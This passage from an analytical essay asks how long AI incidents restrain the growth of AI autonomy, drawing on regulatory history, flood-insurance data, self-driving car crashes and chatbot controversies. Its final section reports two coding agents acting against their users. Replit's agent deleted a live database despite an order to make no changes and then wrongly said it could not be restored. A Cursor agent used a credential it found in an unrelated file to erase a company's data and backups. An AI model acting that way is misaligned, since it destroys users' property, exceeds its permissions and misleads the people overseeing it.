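- People thought the same thing could happen to them, because they lived nearby or relied on similar technology or institutions.
- Advocates told a convincing story about the cause.
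- Several similar crises happened, which added pressure and gave people time to improve the proposals.

These conditions fit the 1938 drug law and the 1958 aviation law well, but the East Palestine derailment met most of them too, so they are best read as raising the odds of new rules. Wiener (2014), one of the book's editors, writes that crises "sometimes" spur regulatory change, and that people may find an accident more scandalous in a safer society.

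Balleisen also warned that the process often takes a decade or more, because investigators need time to find the causes and officials need time to write and apply the rules. A company can change its agents' permissions overnight, so a law designed after one incident may take effect when agents work quite differently.

### The accidents that left no law

The many disasters in histories of regulation don't show that disasters usually lead to regulation. Historians mostly start with an important law and look back for what prompted it, so they leave out accidents that prompted nothing.

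Suppose a country has 500 serious accidents over fifty years and passes ten major safety laws, nine of them soon after an accident. A historian who studied the laws would find that 90% followed an accident, while one who studied the accidents would find that fewer than 2% led to a law. Only the second figure helps to predict whether the next accident will lead to a law, and for most kinds of accident nobody knows it.

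Comparing the successes with a couple of failures doesn't solve the problem, because the Deepwater Horizon and East Palestine accidents are also famous, unlike most accidents that changed nothing. *Policy Shock* has the same limitation, since its cases are all crises large enough to attract historians. Its explanations of why responses differ can still be sound, but they can't show how likely an ordinary accident is to lead to any response.

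The mass shooting study comes closest to avoiding this bias, and it found a modest rise in bills and no clear rise in restrictions. But it included only shootings that killed at least four people. Only about one firearm law passed for every six firearm bills that legislators introduced in those years, so a rise in bills is weak evidence that the law will change.

Even where a law did follow an accident, part of the change was coming anyway, perhaps later or in a weaker form. The drug bill, the aviation agency and the German phase-out all existed in some form before the accidents. An AI law that passes soon after an incident may also have been on its way already, and counting it as a consequence would then overstate the effect of incidents.

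### The last failure or the wider practice

Even a strict rule may do little to change the wider practice if it covers only the thing that went wrong. The rules that followed the accidents above vary widely in how much they cover.

| Accident | What failed | What the response covered |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | an untested solvent in one medicine | evidence of safety for every new drug |
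| Grand Canyon | two crews' ability to see each other | control of civil and military airspace |
| Deepwater Horizon | one well's seals and blowout preventer | well design, safety management and the agency itself |
| East Palestine (bill only) | one overheated wheel bearing | detectors, inspections, hazardous cargo and crew size |
| Fukushima, in Germany | backup power and cooling | every nuclear power plant |

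Congress responded to the 1937 deaths with a general rule rather than a ban on diethylene glycol in medicines, requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The rule did not require them to show that the drug worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe.

The breadth of the response to an accident seems to depend on which proposals advocates had ready. The train that derailed in East Palestine had three people aboard, including a trainee, so a two-person crew requirement would have made no difference. The bill included the requirement because rail unions had wanted it for years. An accident can therefore help wider reforms become law, but those reforms may address problems unrelated to the accident.

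Balleisen and colleagues suggest a standing expert agency to investigate the causes of crises, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Such an agency can look beyond the part that failed, and it has no legislation to promote. If one had investigated the loss of Grigorev's database, it might have asked why the backups disappeared too, and also why so many users run agents with the checks off.

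For AI agents, a narrow rule might require a person to confirm any command that deletes stored data. This would be easy to write and prevent some losses, but companies and users could keep extending what agents do with email, money or other people's computers. A rule modelled on the 1938 act would require evidence that an agent is reliable before it gets more freedom to act. Such a rule would be harder to apply to agents than to medicines, because a drug goes on sale at a definite time, while an agent's autonomy often grows as individual users change settings. A regulator could demand evidence before a company changes the default for everyone, but would have much more trouble checking each programmer who clicks "don't ask again".

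## How long the effect of an incident lasts

The American drug law of 1938 is still in force, with many amendments, while the halt to deepwater drilling after the 2010 oil spill lasted only months. How strongly people react to an accident is a separate question from how long the reaction lasts. How long a reaction lasts is harder to determine, because most case studies stop when a law passes or a bill fails. Measuring how a reaction fades requires the same figure every year, from many places, long after news coverage ends.

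### Insurance after a flood

Flood insurance in the United States provides an estimate of how long an incident's effect lasts. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched the programme's records with floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. Between 1990 and 2007, such floods struck 92% of the counties in the study at least once.

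The government sets the price of flood insurance from flood maps and does not raise it after a flood. The maps rarely changed. If sales jump after a flood, it is most likely because people now think another flood is more probable.

Gallagher compared policies per person in each flooded community with the figure for the year before the flood, adjusting for the community's usual level and for statewide changes each year. Sales showed no trend in the years before a flood, so the later rise probably did not begin before it.

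In the year of a flood, communities had 8% more flood insurance policies per person than the year before. The increase peaked at 9% a year later, a modest response to a disaster, and then steadily shrank. After nine years it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, though a small lasting effect is still possible.

When another flood hit the same community, sales rose and fell in the same way. Sales also rose by about the same amount after cheap floods and expensive ones, so people seem to have ignored how much damage a flood did.

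Flood insurance sales also rose in communities that stayed dry but received the same local television stations as a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community, and the effect lasted about six years. Neither closeness to the water nor a flood history similar to the flooded area's made much difference. News of a disaster elsewhere can apparently change people's behaviour for years, even when it is not very informative for them.

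### Forgetting and moving away

Gallagher tested whether this pattern could come from people who remember every past flood and count them all equally. As a hypothetical example, suppose a town has flooded in 5 of the past 50 years. A homeowner who remembers all 50 years puts the yearly risk at 10%. One more flood raises her estimate to 6 in 51, or about 12%, which gives her little new reason to buy insurance.

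Suppose a homeowner estimates the yearly risk of a flood from past years, but gives each year a tenth less weight than the year after it. His memory amounts to about ten years, and if it contains one flood, his estimate is 10%. A new flood raises it to 19%. Six quiet years bring it back to 10%, and four more take it below 7%, although the risk has never changed. Actual sales of flood insurance fitted this model much better than one with full memory, which predicted too small a jump after a flood and too slow a decline.

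Flood insurance sales may fall back after a flood because new residents never heard of it, which would look the same from outside as existing residents forgetting it. Sales fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed close to their higher level in shrinking ones. But counties where many people arrived each year did not differ reliably from the others, so the evidence on migration is mixed. If newcomers do matter, reactions to AI incidents should fade quickly, because the number of people using agents is growing far faster than the population of any town.

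Some reactions fade only in part. *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks on U.S. Airline Demand* (Ito and Lee, 2003) estimates that the attacks reduced demand for American air travel by more than 30% temporarily, and by a further amount of about 7.4% that had not faded by November 2003. Two years is a short test, though, because flood insurance would also have looked permanently higher after two years. Slower airport security may also explain some of the lasting loss, in which case security rules prolonged the effect after the fear had faded.

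### Attention that moves on

In a 1972 article, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described a typical course for public concern, which he called the "issue-attention cycle". At first, few people notice a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and becomes enthusiastic about solving it. People next realise what a solution would require of them, their interest gradually declines, and the problem ends up getting little attention whether or not anyone has solved it.

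Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested a version of it by listing 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. The figures for public works fit a complete fade, with 16 changes in the 1930s, then 8, 5 and 1 in the next three decades, and none in the rest of the period.

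Activity did not fade so completely in most fields. In those that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. The increase varied by field, and housing was no more active after its peak than before. The count also gives a minor merger the same weight as a powerful new agency. In defence, the Cold War would have kept activity high after 1945 regardless of public attention.

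Downs left it unclear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts, and Peters and Hogwood point out that the order matters a great deal. If the alarm subsides before anyone has set up an agency, nothing remains, but an existing agency has staff, clients and legal duties and does not disappear when interest declines. Later governments tend to rework such an agency. In commerce, the share of changes that replaced one body with another rose from 38% in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

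Downs's own example, the environment, turned out this way. Peters and Hogwood found no federal environmental changes before the 1960s and 33 from then until 1982. According to Kraft's *U.S. Environmental Policy and Politics*, the policies that followed still had "a continuing position of high visibility" some three decades after the environmental movement began.

### Rules that wear away

The law professor John Coffee thinks financial reforms follow a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation tightens sharply after a crash and then loosens. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee 2012) explains this with the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups. Investors rarely organise, because they are numerous and scattered and each has little at stake, and this gives an advantage to the banks, which are few, rich and well organised. A crash briefly reverses the advantage, because ambitious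 politicians can then gain from mobilising the public. When public anger subsides, the banks regain their influence over how officials write, enforce and amend the rules.

The case that *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) covers in most detail is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks. The act also required regulators to restrain bonuses that encouraged bankers to take excessive risks. According to Coffee, the regulators drafted rules in 2011 and 2016, adopted neither, and then dropped the project.

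Rolling back a rule does not always reduce safety. Coffee accepts that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low and that laws written in a hurry often need trimming. But he warns that the banks released in 2018 were large enough to matter, because they would have included Countrywide, one of the mortgage lenders blamed for the 2008 crisis.

Five years later Silicon Valley Bank, which was also in the released range, collapsed. The Federal Reserve's own review mainly blamed the bank's managers, but found that the looser approach after the 2018 law had also impeded supervision. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* disputes the finding about supervision and blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's tightening of financial conditions. Duffus's *Deregulation Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that the government then reacted to the bank failures of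 2023 by reducing oversight, which would be a departure from the cycle. Duffus works for a company that sells compliance services, so she has an interest in the subject.

The retreat after an incident can last from a few years to more than a century. Britain's Parliament restricted the founding of companies after the South Sea Bubble burst in 1720, and kept the limits until the railways needed large amounts of capital. American securities laws from the 1930s remained almost unchanged for about fifty years. Coffee suggests that the crash of 1929 had more vivid villains than the 2008 crisis, and that the new rules matched their misdeeds. Few voters in 2018 had an opinion on how large a bank should be before stricter rules apply.

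European rules adopted after 2008 came more slowly, but by 2018 they had not been rolled back to a comparable extent. Coffee attributes the difference to politics, since in the United States one party can win control and undo its rival's work, while no single election changes who governs the European Union.

### Powers that remain

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises have a ratchet effect on the size of government. Government takes on new powers during a war or depression and gives up some of them afterwards, but it remains larger than it would have been without the crisis.

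Higgs's article for Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of New York City's rent control, which dates from the Second World War. Wartime powers tend to survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, which officials can use again in peacetime. Crises also change what people believe government is for. Many Americans who had opposed a large government in 1930 favoured one by 1945, and the Employment Act of 1946 gave the federal government a continuing duty to manage the economy.

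It is hard to tell a ratchet from a trend that was rising anyway. Sweden fought in neither world war, yet its government spending rose from 10.4% of national output in 1913 to 64.1% in 1996, the highest share in the article's table. Higgs accepts that a long-run trend existed but argues that crises altered it.

Powers that governments gained in a crisis lasted partly because government was already growing, whereas a limit on AI agents has to survive a trend towards more autonomy. This weakens the comparison with AI. A crisis could even lead to a lasting increase in AI autonomy, because a hospital or an army that lets AI systems act without approval during an emergency may find reasons to continue afterwards.

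### What keeps a limit in place

Downs wrote about public attention, Coffee about rules that a strong industry wants to remove, and Higgs about powers that officials and beneficiaries want to keep. The effects of one AI incident could follow all three patterns. News coverage might end in a month, and companies might persuade a legislature to weaken a reporting duty three years later, while a new inspection agency kept operating.

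How long the effect lasts depends a lot on whether the response to an incident continues by default. A flood policy lapses unless the homeowner renews it, so Gallagher suggests contracts that run for several years or renew automatically, which would keep purchases near the level they reach just after a flood. Similarly, a limit on AI agents that has an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win another vote when few people remember the incident, while a limit without one stays in force until its opponents find the votes to repeal it. The banking pay rules failed at an earlier stage, because the act left them for regulators to write and the regulators delayed.

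An agency with its own staff can keep checking after the public loses interest, as the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants did after Three Mile Island. An agency can also continue to exist while doing much less. Dodd-Frank created a bureau to protect borrowers, but by 2018 the administration had put a critic of the bureau in charge of it and Congress had exempted smaller banks from its rules. If an agency's budget needs annual approval, opponents have a chance every year to weaken the agency without abolishing it.

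Limits also lose support when they work. *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation* (Aizenman, 2009) models voters who are unsure how likely a crisis is. Each year without a crisis makes one seem less likely to them, so they support less regulation, even if regulation helped prevent a crisis. Similarly, a rule that stopped agents from deleting databases would look like a pointless delay after a few years.

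### A model of cuts and creep

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much of an incident's effect must last to halt the expansion of autonomy. Suppose accepted autonomy could be measured in points and rises by 1 point a month. Two incidents a year each cut it by 12 points. A share k of each cut is permanent, and the rest fades before the next incident.

Creep then adds 12 points a year, while the two incidents permanently remove 24k points:

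yearly change = 12 − 24k

If k is one quarter, autonomy grows by 6 points a year, half its normal pace. Suppose it stands at 40 when an incident on 1 January cuts it to 28. By July, 9 of the 12 lost points have returned and creep has added 6, so it stands at 43. A second incident in July cuts it to 31, and the same recovery and creep bring it to 46 by the next January. Someone who looked only at the weeks after each incident would see two large falls, even though autonomy rose over the year.

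Creep stops only if k reaches one half. Above that, autonomy falls from year to year.

An incident's long-run effect on autonomy is the part of its initial cut that becomes permanent. An incident that cuts autonomy by 24 points, with a tenth of the cut remaining, lowers it by 2.4 points in the long run. One that cuts autonomy by 6 points, with half remaining, lowers it by 3. Doubling the initial cut therefore has the same long-run effect as doubling k, the share that remains. But people who want safer AI can't decide how frightening the next accident will be, and so how large a cut it will cause, whereas legislators and companies do decide whether a limit expires.

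If people get used to incidents, as animals do to repeated shocks, each cut might be a fifth smaller than the one before. The cuts would then run 12, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, and their total would never exceed 60 points (12 divided by one fifth). Creep adds 60 points every five years, so it would eventually outweigh the cuts even if they were all permanent.

| Share of each cut that lasts (k) | Yearly change if cuts stay at 12 | Total change after 2 years if cuts shrink | Total change after 10 years if cuts shrink |
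|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +12 | +24 | +120 |
| ¼ | +6 | +15 | +105 |
| ½ | 0 | +6 | +90 |
| 1 | −12 | −11 | +61 |

With shrinking cuts and a k of 1, autonomy is 11 points lower after two years, so a legislator could reasonably believe the limits were working. But by the end of the fifth year, autonomy is above its starting level.

It is unclear whether cuts to AI autonomy shrink with each new incident. Purchases of flood insurance rose as much after later floods as after earlier ones, perhaps because years passed between them. A series of accidents can also produce a stronger law than one accident would, as the air collisions of the 1950s did.

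How quickly the effect fades also matters. If each 12-point cut faded completely and evenly over nine years, about as long as the flood effect lasted, new cuts would arrive long before the old ones had gone. Autonomy, measured just before each new incident, would stay below its starting level for more than eight years before climbing past it. A slow enough fade could give governments time to write lasting rules, but it would not replace those rules.

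In the model, incidents change the level of autonomy but not its monthly rate of increase. A rule requiring evidence of reliability before every expansion would lower that rate. If each incident permanently took a tenth of a point off the monthly increase, ten incidents would stop creep without any permanent cut in the level. If each reduction were a fifth smaller than the one before, the reductions would total at most half a point, and creep would continue at no less than half its original rate.

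The model also assumes a fixed two incidents a year. Agents with more freedom would probably cause more incidents, so the restraint on autonomy would strengthen as autonomy grew. But if each incident cuts autonomy by less than the last, the gap between incidents would have to shrink by a fifth each time just to keep autonomy constant.

### How to measure k for AI

There seems to be no published estimate of k for AI agents. Because k concerns what people let AI do, it cannot be estimated from polls taken after the AI incidents of 2026, which record what people say about AI.

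Gallagher's method would suit the question. A researcher could follow companies that use coding agents instead of communities, and measure the weekly share of agent actions that run without a person's approval instead of insurance policies. Suppliers can take this share from their own records. For each company whose agent had caused serious harm, the researcher would compare the share with that at similar companies using the same product in the same week. This would remove the effect of new models and default settings, which reach everyone at once. Dividing the gap between the shares after several years by the gap at its widest would give an estimate of k.

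Agent failures are less random than floods. They are more likely at companies that grant the most autonomy, which might have cut back even without a failure. Researchers could partly address this by checking whether autonomy had been rising unusually fast before the failure, as Gallagher checked earlier insurance sales. Every user hears of a famous incident, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers might then use differences in news coverage between countries, as the flood study used local television.

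To measure how long rules last, someone would have to keep a separate record of the limits that governments and companies adopt after each incident, with their expiry dates, budgets and inspection duties, and check every year which ones are still in force. The record would also have to include incidents that led to no limits, and it would have to start soon, because companies seldom announce when they loosen a permission.

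Early estimates of how long an incident's effect lasts will probably be too high. Two years after a flood, most of the extra insurance was still in place, and an observer could easily have mistaken a temporary increase for a permanent one. The flood effect took nine years to fade, and AI agents in their present form are only a few years old, so nobody can yet track the effect of an incident for that long.

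## Which AI incidents have led to limits on AI

Officials and companies have limited AI systems after several incidents, sometimes within days. Most of those limits covered one company, one type of road or one kind of image. Very few reduced what AI systems in general may do without human approval. This is partly because of whom or what people blame when a system fails.

### Whether one AI's failure counts against others

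For an incident to slow the expansion of AI autonomy, distrust has to spread from the system that failed to other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, that tested whether it does. In one, 205 people read a news article about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and others read that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and the second group rated a person doing that job.

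The average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. A random reader from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than a random reader from the person group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a later study, people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalised as much as people who scored badly.

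Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. To test this, they told some participants that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. The difference in how participants judged algorithms and people then disappeared. After a rival's accident, a company could use this by stressing how different its own system is.

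The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Participants rated the chance of error at 5.39 for an algorithm working alone, 4.30 for one under human oversight, and 4.60 for a person.

These studies don't show how much a failure raises suspicion, because none of the participants read about a system that worked. The second algorithm also did the same job as the first, so judging it by the first took less of a leap than judging an email assistant by a coding agent would. The gap was larger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology, and too small to detect among the most comfortable. Enthusiastic users of AI agents are therefore probably the least likely to hold one agent's failure against another.

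*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of error. Its 684 participants read about an office assistant called Ezal, which some thought was an AI and others thought was a human. In one version of the story, Ezal deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for late work, which disrupted colleagues' work. In the other, Ezal downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how prone AIs in general, and humans in general, were to immoral acts.

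Reading about the bad AI raised the rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale. Reading about the bad human barely changed the rating of all humans (4.15 against 4.05), presumably because people know too many humans to judge them all by one. In an earlier experiment, Manoli and colleagues asked about narrower groups, chatbot assistants and human personal assistants. One member's misconduct worsened the ratings of both groups to a similar extent.

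After reading about the bad AI, participants still thought AIs less prone to wrongdoing than people, so the double standard was in how much their opinion changed. They gave their ratings right after reading an invented story, so the experiment can't show whether the change would last a week or affect what people use. Some earlier research comes closer to measuring behaviour. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes participants who worked with several algorithms and, when one performed poorly, became less willing to use unrelated ones.

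### The nearest human takes the blame

Distrust can spread to other AI systems only if people blame the AI. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they often instead blame a human operator who had little control over the automated system that failed. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation.

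One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full during the accident. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Yet within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, and a presidential commission that found systemic problems still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse but objects to an account that leaves out the designers, managers and regulators.

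Findings on blame are mixed. Manoli and colleagues review studies in which people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident, and others in which people blamed an AI less than a human or a company. The results may depend largely on whether a person was nearby to blame.

Elish's idea and the experiment on oversight together imply that a human approval step stops distrust from spreading, even if the person approving isn't paying attention. The step makes people less worried that the next system will fail, and it gives them somebody to blame if it does. A programmer who clicks "approve" on a destructive command can be blamed in this way, and Alexey Grigorev took the blame himself when he said his own process was at fault for the loss of his database.

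### A death in Tempe

Self-driving cars provide the longest record of how people respond to accidents involving autonomous AI. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was in control, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the safety driver to brake, but the driver had been looking down at a phone. Uber had also recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor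 supervision of drivers as contributing factors.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Before the indictment, Elish had used the case to introduce the concept of the moral crumple zone. The concept fits fairly well, although the driver did fail to do her job. She was the only person criminally punished, but Uber made many of the decisions that left her attention as the last safeguard.

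The motoring organisation AAA has regularly asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| Survey | Share afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, a few weeks after the death in Tempe | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

The figures up to April 2018 come from Korosec (2018), *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. The ten-point rise in fear after the accident is too large to be chance, and it undid two thirds of the previous year's fall. The Tempe accident may not explain the whole rise, since a Tesla driver died in California five days later while using the car's driver-assistance system. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) shows that fear was only two points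 lower the next January, a difference within the survey's margin of error.

By 2021 the share had fallen to 54%, according to Teslarati (2024), a news site about electric cars. The rise after Tempe therefore appears to have lasted at least nine months and disappeared within three years. However, the later surveys recorded many people as unsure, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

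The largest rise in the series, 13 points, came between 2022 and 2023, and no single famous accident explains it. Reports of many smaller crashes may have had more effect than one death. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that by 2025 about six in ten drivers were afraid of self-driving cars and 13% would trust one.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days after the death, and Uber stopped testing everywhere else. It resumed testing on the road in Pittsburgh that December, with two people in each car and emergency braking switched on, and sold the self-driving business in 2020. But Arizona continued to welcome Uber's competitor Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. In the same month that Uber resumed testing, Waymo opened a commercial taxi service in the Phoenix area that covered part of Tempe.

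### The end of Cruise

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited the danger to the public, among other reasons, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because officials had not initially learned about the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out what it showed. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in 2024 it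 admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service that December. It cited growing competition and the time and money the business still needed, so the accident may only have hastened a commercial decision.

A human driver caused the original collision, but people still put some of the blame on the taxi for what it did next. The concealment probably made things worse for Cruise, since research on news of accidents has found that people react strongly to signs of incompetent or secretive management.

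A little over four months after the Cruise suspension, California allowed Waymo to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco, which suggests the accident had not turned state officials against driverless cars in general. AAA's next survey, early in 2024, found slightly less fear of them than before the accident.

Longoni and colleagues' participants assumed that another state's algorithm would fail too. California officials had permits, crash reports and regular dealings with each company, so they had better grounds than newspaper readers for treating the companies as different, and may well have been right. But when officials judge each company separately, an accident can help to end one company without slowing the wider technology.

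### Waymo's growth and its freeway ban

Waymo provided about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024. By November 2026 it provided more than half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Its public service reached 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month it also completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, a monthly record for the state, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so they drove themselves much further than the number of rides suggests.

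The public has not become more comfortable with driverless cars as robotaxi services have expanded. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers' comfort with robotaxis declined over those years. A taxi company can still grow quickly, because it needs only enough willing passengers in the cities where it operates. The uncomfortable majority can restrain it only through officials.

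Waymo began offering freeway rides to Californians in November 2025. After its cars drove into closed construction zones in May 2026, the DMV restricted one part of its service and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over the problem (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such recalls usually mean a software update, and the cars continue to work.

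Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three Waymos entered another construction closure, on Highway 101 near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company from California's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo again paused freeway rides in its other markets. The company emphasised that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

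The DMV acted on near misses, although people often find these reassuring when nothing visibly goes wrong. It may not have been reassured because the same failure had recurred after a supposed fix, which makes it harder to believe that the safeguards are working. It could also restrict Waymo's permit within days. The November ban lasts until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The evidence had apparently not been good enough in May.

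The US road safety regulator is also questioning whether a 2025 software recall worked, according to Chen (2026) in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. On 9 November it opened an investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that may still be passing stopped school buses illegally, Claims Journal reports in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

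Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, so its growth is not simply a case of people getting used to a danger. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this record is hard to interpret because the software constantly changes. Still, few companies that sell AI agents can offer a similar safety record.

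In this record, penalties have fallen mainly on individual companies. Uber lost its permission to test in one state and Cruise lost its permits, but their rivals continued. The freeway ban also applies only to Waymo, which kept its city service. California has passed a law for the whole industry, which since July 2026 has let police issue notices when driverless cars break traffic rules. This makes violations easier to record but doesn't require humans to take back any of the driving.

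### Teenagers and companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to artificial characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Parents testified before a US Senate committee in September, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots.

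California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if users might think otherwise, follow a protocol when users express suicidal thoughts, and remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. A similar New York law took effect that November.

The companies also changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, and two months later Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI's change was drastic because those conversations were the main purpose of its service.

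The reaction had limits. The day California's governor signed the chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless companies could show the bots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that the bill might amount to a ban. Adults also kept using chatbots. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025 and 800 million in October, at the height of coverage of the Raine case.

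### Sexual images from Grok

Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

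Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act of 2023, and the European Commission opened its own later that month. xAI first restricted image editing on X to paying subscribers. Days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but journalists could still obtain some such images weeks afterwards. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks after xAI promised safeguards.

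Governments could move this fast partly because they already had laws on sexual images and online platforms, the harm was easy to see and explain, and the demand was simple. xAI could remove the feature without losing much revenue, and very few people were willing to defend it in public.

The new rules for companion chatbots concern children and dangerous conversations, and the action against Grok concerned images. None of these limits restricts what an AI agent can do on a computer without approval, such as running commands, sending email or spending money. A strong public reaction to one kind of AI harm has left those permissions unchanged.

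### Agents that deleted company data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Although Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

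Replit's chief executive apologised publicly. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and promised an easier way to restore lost data and a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything. Lemkin went on using Replit. In September investors valued the company at $3 billion, so one of the year's best-known agent failures evidently did not deter them.

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental businesses. While working on a test system, the agent ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. Railway later recovered the data and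 changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

The founder of PocketOS blamed both Cursor and Railway. An unrestricted token, backups stored beside the data and an agent that went looking for credentials all contributed, and each suggests a different fix. Railway could fix the deletion quickly, but an agent's readiness to use a credential it had found by accident was harder to fix.

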